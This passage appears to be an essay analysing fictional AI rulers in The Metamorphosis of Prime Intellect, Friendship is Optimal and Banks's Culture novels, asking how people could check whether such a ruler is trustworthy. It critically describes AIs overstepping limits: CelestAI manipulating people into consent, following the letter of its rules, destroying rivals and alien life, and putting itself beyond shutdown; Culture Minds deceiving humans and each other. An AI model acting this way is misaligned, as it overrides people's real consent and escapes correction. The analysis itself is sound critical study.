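He explains that Prime Intellect saw a very small risk that the aliens would one day do to humanity what it had just done to them. His own definition of "human" excluded animals and aliens, so the First Law did not protect them. The top of the Action Potential fraction was zero because shutting the aliens down harmed no humans, and the bottom was above zero because leaving them alone carried some risk to humans. The Action Potential was therefore zero, which is below 1, so Prime Intellect had to act however small the risk was and however many aliens there were.

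People in Cyberspace could live happily for centuries without noticing any sign of this. The shutdown also makes it harder to call Prime Intellect a benevolent steward, because at least some well-informed people, including Caroline and Lawrence, would refuse to be kept safe on these terms. Lawrence has tried and failed to change the machine's mind.

### Whether a safe life is a good one

Neither Caroline nor Lawrence thinks that Prime Intellect secretly wishes people harm. Caroline mainly objects to the life it has given them. She is a leading Death Jockey, one of those who pursue pain and death for sport because neither lasts. Death Jockeys sign contracts that stop Prime Intellect from helping them until an agreed time, even if they change their minds. The novel describes extreme violence and sex in graphic detail.

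In the last chapter, Caroline explains to her daughter Nugget what was wrong with Cyberspace. "Nothing mattered," she says, neither pain nor accomplishments. She gives the example of tattoos, which meant little in Cyberspace because people could get them instantly and wish them away. In the wilderness where she and Lawrence later wake up, a large tattoo takes many painful sessions, and she will have it until she dies.

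In his commentary on the novel, Williams argues that happiness is a state but life is a process. He says people enjoy solving a Rubik's Cube because finishing it changes them. He has met card counters so skilled that winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour bored them. If he is right, a ruler that gives people whatever they ask for will eventually leave them with no reason to ask for anything.

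Caroline isn't a typical citizen, though, and Lawrence says that most people are glad to be rid of pain and death. Her own voyage is also evidence against her view. She spent 86 days exploring the hazards of an abandoned spaceship and building a boat from its parts, and more than six months at sea. She didn't know whether she would succeed, and it clearly mattered to her. Cyberspace can therefore provide difficult and absorbing work, but it can't provide a permanent loss if the work fails, so the disagreement is about whether people need that.

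Williams's own life suggests that they may not. He says that his characters' main problem is that they lack purpose, and that he put off writing the sequel because he had found a purpose himself in testing alternative building materials in his garage. This work wasn't a matter of life and death, though Caroline might reply that it was worth doing only because nobody could wish the finished material into existence for him.

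Lawrence and Caroline disagree about which of them has had the fuller life, even when they look at the same numbers on the same television.

### The machine's own uncertainty

Prime Intellect is itself unsure what counts as human, though its most important rule is about human beings. Before the Change, it could identify humans by their DNA, complex brains and use of language. Since then, some people have turned themselves into animals, and others have given up bodies altogether. Lawrence thinks Prime Intellect now counts something as human if it began in a human body and still has desires for Prime Intellect to satisfy. Caroline points out that this is circular, because the Laws tell Prime Intellect to serve humans and it identifies humans as whatever it serves.

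The hardest case is AnneMarie Davis, once Caroline's nurse. She is one of the people who have had Prime Intellect stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains and now do nothing else. Lawrence's second rule was supposed to keep it out of people's minds, but it will stimulate a particular nerve cell if somebody tells it which one. Prime Intellect treats AnneMarie as human but doubts whether she still is. The same rule may make her case harder to judge, because Prime Intellect can't examine her thoughts to see how much of her is left.

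Those doubts have already changed Prime Intellect's behaviour. Caroline drove AnneMarie insane under a Death Jockey contract with no time limit. Prime Intellect's reading for such contracts then fell from 1.12 to 0.99, and it stopped allowing them until people agreed to add time limits, which raised the reading to 1.06.

The doubts also affect Prime Intellect's view of the Change. Lawrence shows Caroline the Action Potential for reversing it, which is 4.6, so Prime Intellect thinks going back would be 4.6 times as bad as carrying on. The number has been falling for 590 years, and AnneMarie's breakdown alone cut it from 37 to about 12. As humans become stranger, the aliens look more human by comparison, so shutting the aliens down looks more like killing people. And if people like AnneMarie are no longer human, the Change has in effect killed them.

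### The argument that ends its rule

Caroline realises that Prime Intellect can hear her, and starts talking to it while she watches the number. The Action Potential for reversing the Change falls as she speaks:

| What Prime Intellect hears | Reading afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4.6 |
| Caroline no longer considers herself human, because nothing is left to work for | 3.8 |
| Reversing the Change might make some people human again, but not those like AnneMarie | 3.2 |
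| More people will fall into AnneMarie's trap, and Prime Intellect will have to help them | 2.8 |
| Given enough time, everybody will fall into it | 1.4 |
| The Change will therefore cause far more death than it prevented | 1.12 |
| Lawrence agrees with Caroline | 1.002 |
| Lawrence asks it to find and stimulate the pleasure centre of his own brain | 0.999 |

The biggest drop follows the claim that everybody will eventually succumb, for which Caroline offers little support. It would be true if everyone always ran the same risk. If one person in a thousand succumbed every year, only about one in 22,000 would be left after ten thousand years. But the people most at risk might succumb first. If the risk were 10% in the first century and halved in every century after that, about 81% of people would never succumb, even in an infinite future. New people are also being born, so humanity could continue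 even if each person eventually succumbed.

Caroline's comparison of deaths is also weak, because she counts what people lose at the end of life in Cyberspace but not the extra time they get. Without the Change, everybody alive at the time would have died, most within a century. Even if life in Cyberspace always ended in AnneMarie's condition, people could have had hundreds or thousands of years first.

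Her argument also conflicts with the ranking of the Laws. She says Prime Intellect will have to help people into the trap because it must obey humans. But if endless pleasure amounts to death, the First Law requires Prime Intellect to refuse, and if it doesn't, these people are not casualties of the Change. Prime Intellect could at least have set a time limit, as it did with the Death Jockeys, and that would have done much less damage than ending the world.

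She still raises a serious worry, because a trap that people can enter at any time and never leave is dangerous over a very long life. Prime Intellect had also been losing confidence in the Change for centuries before she spoke. She gives it a reason to reconsider, but hardly enough reason to abolish Cyberspace.

However, she doesn't need to be right. Lawrence warns her that there aren't enough resources to undo the Change. Once the number falls below 1, the First Law will require Prime Intellect to do something it can't, and he expects this to crash it. Billions of copies of the program run together in a hierarchy, and only a higher copy can restart one that fails. The top copy, which is dealing with Lawrence and Caroline, has no copy above it to restart it.

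This makes the argument more like an attack on a computer system than a debate. Caroline can try a sentence, see what it does to the number and choose the next one. Lawrence's closing request is also a trick. He makes it to push the number past the threshold, and Prime Intellect may not look into his mind to learn why he is asking. Years later, Caroline tells Nugget that they were able to trick the machine and it broke. Caroline can manipulate Prime Intellect partly because its rules are known and its reactions are on display, the same openness that helps people check a ruler.

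Lawrence and Caroline complain that Prime Intellect remade the world without permission, but they then do the same without asking what the rest of humanity wants. Lawrence thinks the most likely result is that everything will freeze forever, and Caroline answers that there is only one way to find out.

### Caroline as a ruler

The simplest reading of the last chapter is that Caroline and Lawrence have destroyed Prime Intellect and lost nearly everything else. They wake as naked adolescents on an Earth without buildings, tools or other people. Nobody finds out whether the alien worlds came back. Caroline, who has practised survival for centuries, is happy for the first time in ages. They walk to Arkansas and found a village, and she wants her new life to last as long as possible.

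Caroline becomes a secretive ruler too. She thinks technology leads back to Prime Intellect, so she buries the arrowheads she finds, never introduces the bow and smashes old stone signs before her children can read them. Her descendants come to regard her and Lawrence as more than human. Caroline and Lawrence's daughter Nugget suspects her parents are hiding something and spends more than sixty years writing on birch bark the words she has overheard, such as "KOMPEWTER" and "PRIMINTELEKT". Caroline has known about the notes for over fifty years and allowed them because they seemed harmless. When she tells Nugget part of the truth, she makes her promise to burn the notes.

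Caroline means well, but some of her descendants will die because hunters without bows have to get close to dangerous animals. She accepts these deaths to delay war. Lawrence never approved of the plan, and she dies unsure whether it was right. She gets the life she wanted, but the ending doesn't show that her family would have chosen that life if they had known the alternative.

On the other reading, which Williams suggests in his commentary, they never left Cyberspace. The sequel, which he has more recently described as about half complete, assumes that everybody wakes up there after the last chapter, though he says it won't be quite that simple. If they never left, Prime Intellect may have learned that people don't always know what they need, and given Caroline danger, hard work and a natural death because those made her happy.

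This would make it better at caring for people but much harder to trust. It once openly refused to answer Lawrence's questions, but now it would have let two people believe for decades that they had killed it. Williams expects Caroline to be furious when she wakes up, and suggests that Prime Intellect might respond with a "controlled forgetting". Lawrence's first added rule forbids it to alter anyone without permission, but it might decide that leaving her memory alone would do more harm. She would then have no way of knowing that it had made that choice.

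## Friendship is Optimal: consent obtained by a superhuman persuader

The ruler in Iceman's *Friendship is Optimal* is CelestAI, whom the characters call Princess Celestia. Unlike Prime Intellect, which remade the world without asking anybody, she has to ask people before she uploads them, and most of humanity says yes. She understands people so well that she can usually get them to agree, whatever they thought beforehand. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that uploading is good for them.

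Iceman had Williams's novel in mind. According to TV Tropes, CelestAI's maker, Hanna, dreams that her creation will discover a basic law of physics and instantly become omnipotent, then scolds herself for magical thinking. CelestAI gets some improbable technology, including tiny robots, but she relies mainly on fast thinking and a superhuman grasp of psychology.

### Why Iceman and Hanna made CelestAI

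Readers of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, helped Iceman edit a draft of the story. He submitted it in mid-November 2012 to FIMFiction, an archive of *My Little Pony* fan fiction, and published it there in instalments.

One of Iceman's aims was to draw attention to AI safety. The story is about CelestAI, a machine that sincerely pursues a goal its maker got slightly wrong. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), he describes how such a machine extrapolates its goal in ways people would disagree with and then sees a reason to improve itself. By then, though, he thought no real AI resembled CelestAI.

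Hanna runs Hofvarpnir Studios and is one of the world's leading AI experts. For an earlier game she built an AI called Loki, which showed signs of wanting to take over the world until the studio shut it down. She thinks it is urgent to build a safe AI before somebody releases a dangerous one. Hasbro wants an online game about ponies, so she builds her AI for that. Contributors to TV Tropes point out that she is rich enough to build any AI she thinks the world needs, but this doesn't seem to occur to her.

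Her fears turn out to be reasonable. A depressed programmer accidentally creates an AI, and CelestAI destroys it when it is about to release a plague that would twist everyone's face into something like a smile. She also hacks websites to delete copies of Hanna's research, and persuades as many as she can of the programmers who know enough to build a rival to upload.

A steward would do this to protect people, but a keeper would also do it to avoid having a competitor. The programmers are also among the people best able to understand CelestAI. Asimov's Machines dealt with their critics in a similar way, if Susan Calvin was right about them, though CelestAI's programmers gain immortality.

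### An open goal and three limits

CelestAI is open about her motive. She repeatedly tells people that she satisfies values through friendship and ponies, and she corrects herself to add the last four words so often that it becomes a running joke.

The danger is in how CelestAI interprets the words. She accepts whatever values people have, because she can't judge anyone morally. She counts as human roughly anything whose brain is structured enough like a human one. She tries to maximize each person's satisfaction. Uploaded citizens earn points called bits, and one of them compares two awards and wonders whether an epiphany will really make him four times happier than a particularly good round of sex. He can't easily check, because CelestAI awards the bits herself and uses them to influence what people do.

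She is hard to classify as either a steward or a keeper. She wants people to be satisfied by their own standards, which is close to stewardship, but she insists on ponies even when something else would satisfy them more. She also manages what people believe about her, as a keeper would.

Hanna forbade CelestAI to upload people without their consent, coerce them into uploading, or alter their minds without permission. CelestAI follows the exact wording of each limit and ignores what Hanna meant by it.

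Under Hanna's definition, CelestAI has a person's consent once they say or write the right words, even if they aren't sober or don't understand what they are agreeing to. A doctor seeking consent for an operation, by contrast, has to explain it to a patient who is in a fit state to decide.

CelestAI's rule against coercion stops her from forcing people to upload, but she can arrange events so that uploading becomes their best remaining option. When Lars, who works at the studio, complains that this amounts to the same thing, she explains that it isn't coercion under the definition in her programming.

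Emigration to her world, Equestria, also puts pressure on everyone who stays behind. People with essential but unsatisfying jobs leave, which makes life outside worse, so more people leave. Suppose a town has a hundred people. The first will upload as soon as CelestAI offers, the second once one person has gone, the third once two have gone, and so on up to the last, who will go once the other ninety-nine have. If CelestAI persuades the first person, the whole town empties. She has threatened nobody and everyone has consented, but the other ninety-nine would have stayed if the first had.

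The rule about altering minds looks stricter, because the person must give permission in words and also want the change at a fundamental level. But uploading itself changes people's minds. New arrivals can use their pony bodies immediately, know how ponies behave in company, and find other ponies attractive. Anyone who agrees to upload is therefore accepting mental changes that CelestAI has chosen, whether or not they know what those changes are.

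CelestAI rarely lies outright, because people might stop trusting her if they caught her. Her programming sometimes compels her to tell the truth. She can still mislead people by leaving things out or by saying things that are true only in a narrow sense.

### How Lars comes to agree

Lars doesn't want to be a pony and thinks Equestria is too girly. He is very critical of the uploading deal that CelestAI negotiates with Hasbro, but goes along with it because it will make him rich and let him take credit for the idea.

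The deal succeeds, and so many people emigrate that his money becomes less and less useful. He complains to CelestAI that there is no point in being rich if he can't spend his money on making himself happy. He helped cause this problem without being forced to.

CelestAI makes him come to talk to her at an Equestria Experience centre, where people can visit her world. He is furious when she calls him by his pony name, Hoppy Times. She gives him one virtual beer, which makes him drunk. TV Tropes says the story suggests that she injected a large amount of alcohol into his real bloodstream. While he is drunk, she gets him to agree to upload. His agreement satisfies Hanna's rule, though few courts would accept it as consent.

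His first month as a pony is miserable. Then he learns that CelestAI could have altered his mind to make him enjoy it, and that he would have refused if he had known about this at the start. He asks why she didn't arrange things so that he would come to want the change. She stares at him until he realises that she did, by using the terrible month to get him to ask for it.

She makes the change at his request. From then on, Hoppy Times spends most of his time drinking and having sex, in a world with almost a hundred mares to every stallion.

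CelestAI could defend what she did. Lars knew nothing about life as a pony when he arrived but a lot a month later, and people usually choose better once they have some experience of what they are choosing. A doctor might reasonably let a stubborn patient find out for himself that he needs a painkiller. CelestAI also waited for Lars's permission, as Hanna's rule required.

But a trial period is a good test only if it could end either way. CelestAI let Lars have a bad month because she expected it to make him ask for the change. If a pleasant month would have worked better, she would presumably have given him one. His request shows that she predicted him correctly, but it is not much evidence that the change was good for him. Uploading had also destroyed his body, so he couldn't go home and could only stay miserable or let her alter him.

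The month also shows what a ruler may be willing to do when it adds up satisfaction over an endless life. Suppose, in invented units, that the bad month took 100 units of satisfaction from Lars and the change gave him one extra unit every month afterwards. He would be better off after a little more than eight years, and he can expect to live for millions. By this reasoning, CelestAI could justify making someone miserable for years if that led them to permit a lasting improvement, and none of Hanna's three limits rules this out.

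Once CelestAI has changed Lars, his opinion is weak evidence of whether the change was a good idea. Lars, now called Hoppy Times, enjoys being a pony because she altered him to enjoy it, so he would probably approve of the change even if the old Lars had been right to refuse it.

### The friends she makes for people

CelestAI persuades David, another player, through his loneliness. In the game he meets Butterscotch, a shy unicorn whom another pony is bullying. He stands up for her, and the game raises his kindness score by two. They start a romance before he uploads. At this stage CelestAI is playing Butterscotch. She controls every character that isn't a human player, though many players don't realise this at first.

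To get David to upload, CelestAI tells him that most of the attractive women at college are chasing a minority of bad boys, and that people lied when they told him girls want someone sweet. According to TV Tropes, the story leaves open whether this is true, but the argument is very effective on David.

After David uploads as Light Sparks, CelestAI gives Butterscotch a mind of her own. Butterscotch keeps most of her history, but CelestAI revises parts of it, including the constant bullying. The couple live in a "shard", a part of Equestria that CelestAI has designed around its residents. David's shard has about twenty mares to every stallion.

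Iceman has said that CelestAI values these created ponies as much as humans, and they are happy with their lives. Still, she makes them to satisfy somebody else. Human parents also have children for reasons of their own, but they can't design a child to fall in love with a particular stranger. Butterscotch might sincerely say that she wouldn't want any other life, but it would be hard to know how to interpret this, because CelestAI chose what she wants.

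The companions also make it harder for people to check their ruler after uploading. A citizen who begins to doubt CelestAI will probably talk to friends, and she designed most of them. They may be honest and still know only what she gave them. In Williams's novel, Lawrence and Caroline could argue about Prime Intellect because it hadn't created either of them. David can meet his old friend James, who now runs a coffee shop in Equestria, but only when the shop is connected to David's shard, and CelestAI runs that connection.

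### What the reader sees and the citizens don't

Readers learn what CelestAI does outside Equestria. The last human on Earth never agrees to upload. Soon after he dies, CelestAI starts turning the planet into computer hardware, which kills everything still living there. She then sends out probes and does the same to the rest of the Milky Way, and later to other galaxies.

CelestAI also kills intelligent beings that don't meet her definition of human. In one distant galaxy she finds a six-limbed species whose brains meet the definition, so she persuades them to upload. She turns the others into material for her computers. Hanna never considered this when she wrote the limits, and TV Tropes says that nobody inside Equestria is likely to find out or be able to stop it.

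Prime Intellect also used a definition of "human" that left out aliens, but it shut down their worlds to protect people, whereas CelestAI wants to use the aliens' atoms. Lawrence at least knew what Prime Intellect had done and could tell Caroline.

People deciding whether to upload couldn't have observed any of this, because CelestAI hadn't done it yet. But they could have worked it out by taking her stated goal literally. She cares only about satisfying human values, and more computing power lets her do more of it, so she sees a forest or an alien city as wasted material.

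### What a person could find out before uploading

The first uploads give observers little warning. Many are terminally ill people, to whom even a risky offer of immortality is attractive. Another is Rachel, a girl who runs away from her abusive mother to an Equestria Experience centre and becomes a pegasus called Almond Tart. CelestAI has probably saved her from a terrible childhood, but has also let a child make an irreversible decision. An observer could see from this how little CelestAI requires for consent, although a kind ruler might make an exception for a child in danger.

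However many people later agree to upload, their consent is weak evidence that uploading benefits them if CelestAI can persuade almost anyone. Suppose, with invented figures, that people read about uploading in a plain leaflet, and that 60% of those it would benefit agree, as do 20% of those it would harm. People who would benefit are three times as likely to agree, so knowing that someone agreed raises their chance of benefiting from 50% to 75%. Now suppose that CelestAI talks to everyone instead, and that 99% of the first group and 98% of the second agree. Knowing that someone agreed then raises the chance from 50% to only about 50.3%.

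So people would learn more from one another's decisions if CelestAI were worse at persuading them. Near-universal agreement should make an observer a little suspicious. Lars and David want very different things from life, and it would be surprising if the same irreversible step were obviously right for both of them. It might be, since almost everyone dislikes dying, but then CelestAI probably wouldn't have needed to use beer to get consent.

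Talking to CelestAI for longer might not help. Steven Bukal, a LessWrong reader who commented on Iceman's draft, liked how the story shows that people probably leave a conversation with a superintelligence in whatever state of mind it wants. He suggested making this clearer by having her adapt more to each person, and perhaps even tell different people contradictory things.

If CelestAI contradicted herself, a journalist who collected a hundred of her conversations might catch her making incompatible promises. But a careful CelestAI could avoid this by telling each person different true things. The journalist would then learn that she picks her arguments for their effect. That would be worth knowing, but it wouldn't show that uploading was a bad idea, since human doctors also talk differently to different patients.

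Specific questions might be the best check. CelestAI told Lars how narrowly she defines coercion, so she sometimes reveals awkward facts. Someone could ask what she will change in their mind during uploading, which beings she doesn't count as human, and what she plans to do with the Earth once people have left. Even an evasive answer to the last question would be informative. But a person would have to think of the question first, and even Hanna hadn't thought about what would happen to everything that wasn't human.

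Even people who learned the truth might not have been able to stop CelestAI. Bukal worried that readers unfamiliar with AI risk would wonder why nobody tries to shut her down. He assumed that she had made herself invulnerable to human technology before doing anything that would antagonise people. Terrorists in Afghanistan do attempt suicide bombings against her centres, but achieve nothing.

Hanna had the best chance of understanding CelestAI in time. TV Tropes mentions hints that she mostly knew what would happen and accepted it because a worse AI might otherwise have taken over first. If so, her decision resembles Byerley's, since she could think CelestAI's rule was seriously flawed and still prefer it to the likely alternative. She uploads too, and becomes Princess Luna, Celestia's sister in the cartoon.

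### "Caelum Est Conterrens"

Iceman let other writers set stories in the same world. One of them, Chatoyance, wrote "Caelum Est Conterrens" (Latin for roughly "heaven is terrifying"). The heroine, Síofra, is a middle-aged woman who loves the game and has to face what moving into it permanently would mean. The questions in the story's summary are whether she can hope to understand such a move and, more importantly, whether she can trust CelestAI.

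Even if Síofra were sure that CelestAI was telling the truth, she might not understand what it would be like to live for millions of years as a program. Honest answers would settle her doubt about CelestAI's motive, but she would still be unsure whether that life was worth having.

If Síofra asks CelestAI outright whether to trust her, the answer won't help much, because a steward and a keeper are about equally likely to say yes. An explanation would be more useful if Síofra could check it against another source, but it may also be the most persuasive one CelestAI could find for her.

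She can also judge CelestAI by its behaviour, but readers commenting on the early chapters disagreed about what that behaviour showed. The game pronounces Síofra's name perfectly when it first speaks to her, with no sign that anyone has taught it how. One reader found this unnerving. Another replied that people who play games accept this kind of thing, since otherwise there would be no point in playing.

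CelestAI also tells Síofra to go to bed. An ordinary company that wanted to keep her playing would be unlikely to do this, so it is some evidence that CelestAI cares about her. But it is much weaker evidence against a patient ruler that wants Síofra for eternity, because such a ruler loses little by giving up one evening, and sending her to bed is a good way to win her trust.

One confused reader asked whether the game caused Síofra's poor performance at work and her kitchen counters full of instant noodles, or whether she already lived like this when she got it. Síofra has good reason to ask the same question. Equestria may be a rescue if her life was already going badly, but if the game made it worse, CelestAI is offering to solve a problem she helped to cause, as she did with Lars and his money.

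In the same discussion, a commenter who appears to be Iceman concedes that he should have made CelestAI talk differently to different characters in his own story. He wasn't worried about Chatoyance giving her another voice, because CelestAI would be adapting herself to Síofra. If so, Síofra can't find out what CelestAI is like by asking another player, because CelestAI will have adapted herself to that player too.

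### Horror story or acceptable future

Readers disagree about whether CelestAI's world is a utopia or a nightmare. According to TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal*, a page of audience reactions, some readers needed to be told that the story was meant as cosmic horror rather than wish fulfilment.

The case for reading the story as horror is strong. CelestAI kills every other living thing on Earth and an unknown number of alien civilisations. She gets people drunk, makes them unhappy and exploits their loneliness to get the spoken consent she needs. Afterwards she can remove most of the reasons they might have had to complain. A small mistake in her goal causes all this, and by the time it matters nobody can correct it.

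Readers who would accept CelestAI's offer can point to the lives people lead in Equestria. Nobody ages or gets ill, and a pony who "dies" wakes up in hospital after some pain. Few citizens seem to get bored even after hundreds of millions of years, though this is less impressive given that CelestAI will remove a person's capacity for boredom on request. She also lets people die if they ask, but only if she is convinced that it would satisfy their values.

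CelestAI also has a better answer than Prime Intellect does to Caroline's complaint that people who get everything for nothing have nothing to work for. She lets David start as a unicorn who doesn't know how to use his horn for magic, almost certainly because he values learning it for himself. If Caroline valued danger and hard work, CelestAI would presumably provide them too. Caroline might object that CelestAI would control how difficult everything was, but many people enjoy games and sports whose difficulty someone else controls.

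A post called *Friendship is Optimal*, on a forum for the Eldraeverse, a separate science fiction setting, makes a different case for accepting CelestAI. Its writer thinks humanity was absurdly lucky because it could easily have got the smile plague. Instead, most people in the story survive as minds recognisably descended from their old selves and have their values satisfied.

People disagree partly because they compare Equestria with different things. It looks good compared with ordinary life, which includes cancer, and very good compared with the plague, but much worse compared with the world Hanna could have created by leaving out the ponies and counting aliens as people. A reader could accept the offer from a hospital bed and still think that building CelestAI was a terrible mistake.

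But comparisons don't resolve the question of the aliens. Even if all the citizens of Equestria agreed that their lives were wonderful, they would be speaking only for those CelestAI decided to keep. If she destroyed even two inhabited worlds with populations the size of Earth's, she killed more people than she rescued from Earth. Readers who call the story a utopia either give those deaths little weight or are thinking only about what they would do in David's position, with his knowledge.

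The Eldraeverse writer would like an AI with tighter consent rules. A sobriety rule would have kept Lars from consenting after drinking beer, and a waiting period would have given him time to reconsider. But CelestAI could have waited until his money was worthless and asked him again when he was sober. Hanna could have gone further and forbidden CelestAI to persuade anyone, but then CelestAI couldn't have told a dying patient that uploading existed, because she would have known that mentioning it was enough to make the patient say yes.

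## Banks's Culture novels: many rulers who watch one another

CelestAI has no equal, so once people live in Equestria, nobody can check or overrule her. The Culture, the interstellar society in Iain M. Banks's novels, has many AIs called Minds, and none is in charge of the rest. A Mind that mistreated its people would face opposition from the others, and people who disliked one Mind could move to another's ship or habitat. Humans still can't follow what the Minds are thinking, but they don't have to rely entirely on one machine's character.

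### How the Culture works

In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) describes a loose federation about nine thousand years old, with some thirty trillion people from seven or eight humanoid species. Most live on Orbitals, ring-shaped habitats about three million kilometres across. A machine at the centre, often a Mind, helps run each Orbital's transport, factories and communications. Other people live on ships, the largest of which carry millions. A Mind is to its ship roughly what a brain is to a body. The ship needs no crew, and Banks gives the humans aboard a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

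The Culture has no money and no laws. People who behave badly stop getting invited to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a slap-drone, a machine that follows them for life to prevent another killing. In *Why the Culture Wins*, Heath (2017) treats the slap-drone as the Culture's substitute for a criminal justice system.

Anyone can propose a vote on anything, and everyone it affects, human or machine, has one vote. A Hub or some other machine usually carries out the result, so the voters depend on machines to follow their decision. Passengers on ships have less say, though according to Banks even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when passengers suggest a detour to see a supernova. A passenger who gets the detour can't tell whether the ship listened or was already going that way.

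People can also leave the Culture by joining another civilisation, or by getting a starship that has no Mind and flying it themselves. Those who renounce the Culture lose its technology. Contact, the service that deals with other civilisations, supervises their arrival in a new society so that they don't start with too great an advantage over the locals. Large groups have left too. When the Culture voted on whether to fight the Idirans, a religious warrior species, a minority of ships and habitats declared themselves neutral and became known as the Peace faction. Millions of its ships and hundreds of its Orbitals never came back.

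Banks also describes two ways the Culture can find out that something is wrong with it. People can change sex within about a year, so if life were better for women, the number of women would gradually rise. Most people have glands that release drugs on command without side effects. If nearly everyone spent nearly all their time drugged, that would show ordinary life had become unattractive.

These signals are better evidence than a ruler's assurances, because they come from trillions of separate choices. But they measure whether people like their lives, which a keeper might also want. They also work only if nobody has tampered with what people enjoy, and almost everyone in the Culture carries engineered genes.

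### Where the Minds' kindness comes from

Other AIs have designed the Culture's AIs for almost all of its history. Banks says they design new AIs to want to live, to want experience and understanding, and to enjoy their own thinking. An AI could have all of these traits without caring about humans, because it could find them fascinating and still harm them.

Banks gives further reasons in his essay for expecting good relations. The Culture gives its dull work to machines too simple to be conscious, so no AI has grounds for resentment. An AI that filled the galaxy with copies of itself, or with anything uniform, would find the result boring. He also thinks it quite possible that AIs would agree to help the civilisation that made them, because designers may be able to adjust the software to encourage this.

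The reasoning about boredom is the weakest of these because it assumes that every clever machine enjoys variety, and CelestAI, which fills several galaxies with ponies, is a counterexample. The point about software is more promising, and Banks returned to it in *Look to Windward* (2000). *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* (Fetlińska, 2018) quotes a passage from the novel explaining that it would be foolish to build something cleverer than yourself that loathed you. The Culture's AIs therefore carry some of the character of the species that made them. Various civilisations have tried to make "perfect" AIs with none of their makers' values, but these almost always Sublime at once, leaving the material universe for good.

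Even in Banks's universe, intelligence doesn't make a machine kind to people. A citizen who wants to know whether the Minds are benevolent has to trust the original builders and every generation of Minds that designed the next one. Vincent Silver had the same problem with Asimov's Machines after only ten design steps.

The designers also leave some things to chance. In a passage from *The Player of Games* that Leach (2018) quotes in *Iain M. Banks*, they let part of the character of a drone (a mobile machine of roughly human intelligence) develop during construction, and accept that individuality makes drones less predictable. The few machines that turn out antisocial can choose to cooperate in their own redesign, accept a limited role, or go into a supervised exile.

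### An enemy's view in *Consider Phlebas*

Horza, the hero of the first Culture novel (1987), belongs to a species that can imitate other people's bodies. He works for the Idirans in their war with the Culture, though he doesn't share their religion and knows they have killed a great many people. He supports them because they are living creatures with living rulers, while the Culture has handed itself over to machines. He expects the machines to notice one day how wasteful their humans are.

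His opinion has some value because the Minds didn't raise him or design his friends. But he has no special knowledge of what the Minds want. He can see that they are in charge, which nobody in the Culture denies, and he infers their motives.

The Idirans have sent Horza to capture a Mind hiding in tunnels on a dead planet. Idiran soldiers get there first, kill others of his species at a base on the surface, and refuse to believe that he is their ally. Perosteck Balveda, the Culture agent who has been his enemy throughout, tries to save his life and fails. He can't learn much about the Minds from this, since a keeper could employ decent people too. But it does weaken his argument, because he has compared the Culture with an ideal world without machine rule, and the actual alternative is the Idirans.

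His prediction also fails, at least for a long time. In a review for Strange Horizons, John Aegard counts eight hundred years between the earliest and latest events in the novels published by then, with the Culture mostly unchanged. The Minds still haven't got rid of their humans, which is evidence against the idea that they merely tolerate people until they can replace them. They could still be keeping people because they enjoy having them as pets.

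The Culture's own people have doubts as well. Norman points out in *The Culture of 'The Culture'* that even Fal 'Ngeestra, one of the rare humans whose insight the Minds ask for, can't say exactly what the Culture is or where it ends.

Balveda doubts whether the Culture should have fought the war, which killed about 851 billion people and machines. According to an appendix to the novel, she has herself put into suspended animation and asks to be woken when the Culture can show statistically that the war was justified, meaning that more people would probably have died if the Idirans had gone on expanding. The Culture wakes her after more than four centuries, along with several million others who asked for the same thing, and she kills herself a few months later.

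Balveda asks for a definite test, which Byerley never gets from the Machines. But the test compares real deaths with the deaths in a history that never happened, and only the Minds could calculate those. Banks told Roberts (2014), who interviewed him by email for a doctoral thesis, that from the beginning the Culture had to be able to prove, and not just assert, that it was generally doing the right thing. Such a proof is unlikely to reassure a citizen who doesn't already trust the Minds, because it depends on their calculations.

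### What Gurgeh learns in *The Player of Games*

Jernau Gurgeh is one of the Culture's best game players, and he is bored. A drone called Mawhrin-Skel says that Special Circumstances, Contact's covert branch, threw it out because of its personality. It offers to help him cheat to try for a victory that no Culture player has ever achieved, and he accepts. The drone records everything and threatens to expose him unless he takes a mission from Contact and asks for the drone's old job back in return.

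Contact sends Gurgeh to the Empire of Azad, a cruel state that fills its offices, including the throne, according to the results of an enormously complicated game. Gurgeh plays better than anybody expected and reaches the final against the emperor. The emperor, who is losing, turns the final into a massacre and dies in it. Flere-Imsaho, the fussy little drone that has been Gurgeh's guide, then reveals that it works for Special Circumstances and that Contact has been using Gurgeh to help bring down the Empire.

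On the last page the narrator signs off as Flere-Imsaho and adds its other name, Mawhrin-Skel. The drone that blackmailed Gurgeh and the drone that looked after him were the same machine, so the blackmail was part of the plan. Banks never shows Gurgeh finding this out.

Special Circumstances chooses its cover story well. The Culture does produce a few machines with bad characters, so a bitter, rejected drone seems plausible. The later confession to Gurgeh is also well judged, because learning that Contact has used him explains everything odd about the mission and gives him less reason to look for another secret. If he did become suspicious, he would mostly have to ask the people and machines who deceived him.

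A steward could still have done all this. The Empire tortures people for entertainment, and deceiving one bored man seems a small harm if it ends that. But Gurgeh wasn't allowed to decide whether to accept that harm, just as CelestAI gave Lars no say in his miserable first month.

The Culture also monitors Gurgeh's character. When he begins to change after a long time speaking the Empire's language, the drone gets him to speak Marain, the Culture's own language, again. Banks told Roberts that the Culture made Marain to encourage people to think clearly, rationally and even humanely, and he conceded that this meant it wasn't culturally neutral. A friend might do what the drone did to help someone who was picking up an empire's habits, but a keeper would also do it, to stop its humans from developing opinions it hadn't planned for.

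### The conspiracy in *Excession*

Most humans in the Culture know nothing about the main events of *Excession* (1996), which take place among the Minds. A black sphere appears in space and resists every attempt to examine it. An informal group of Minds, the Interesting Times Gang, takes charge of the Culture's response. Meanwhile the Affront, a species famous for its cruelty, steals a fleet of stored Culture warships and tries to seize the sphere.

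Members of the group turn out to have manipulated the Affront into doing this. They think the Culture has a moral duty to stop the Affront's cruelty, and they want an excuse for a war that the rest of the Culture would not otherwise fight.

Other Minds find out, at least in part. Two ships, the *Shoot Them Later* and the *Serious Callers Only*, become suspicious and privately compare what they know. The *Attitude Adjuster*, which helped the Affront take the warships, eventually destroys itself out of guilt. The *Sleeper Service*, a very large ship that most Minds consider a harmless eccentric, releases a huge fleet of its own and stops the stolen one.

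The conspirators, who aren't keepers, oppose cruelty so strongly that they are willing to deceive their own society, and many readers will sympathise with them. A human who learned of the plot would have reason to think better of the Minds' motives but worse of their conduct.

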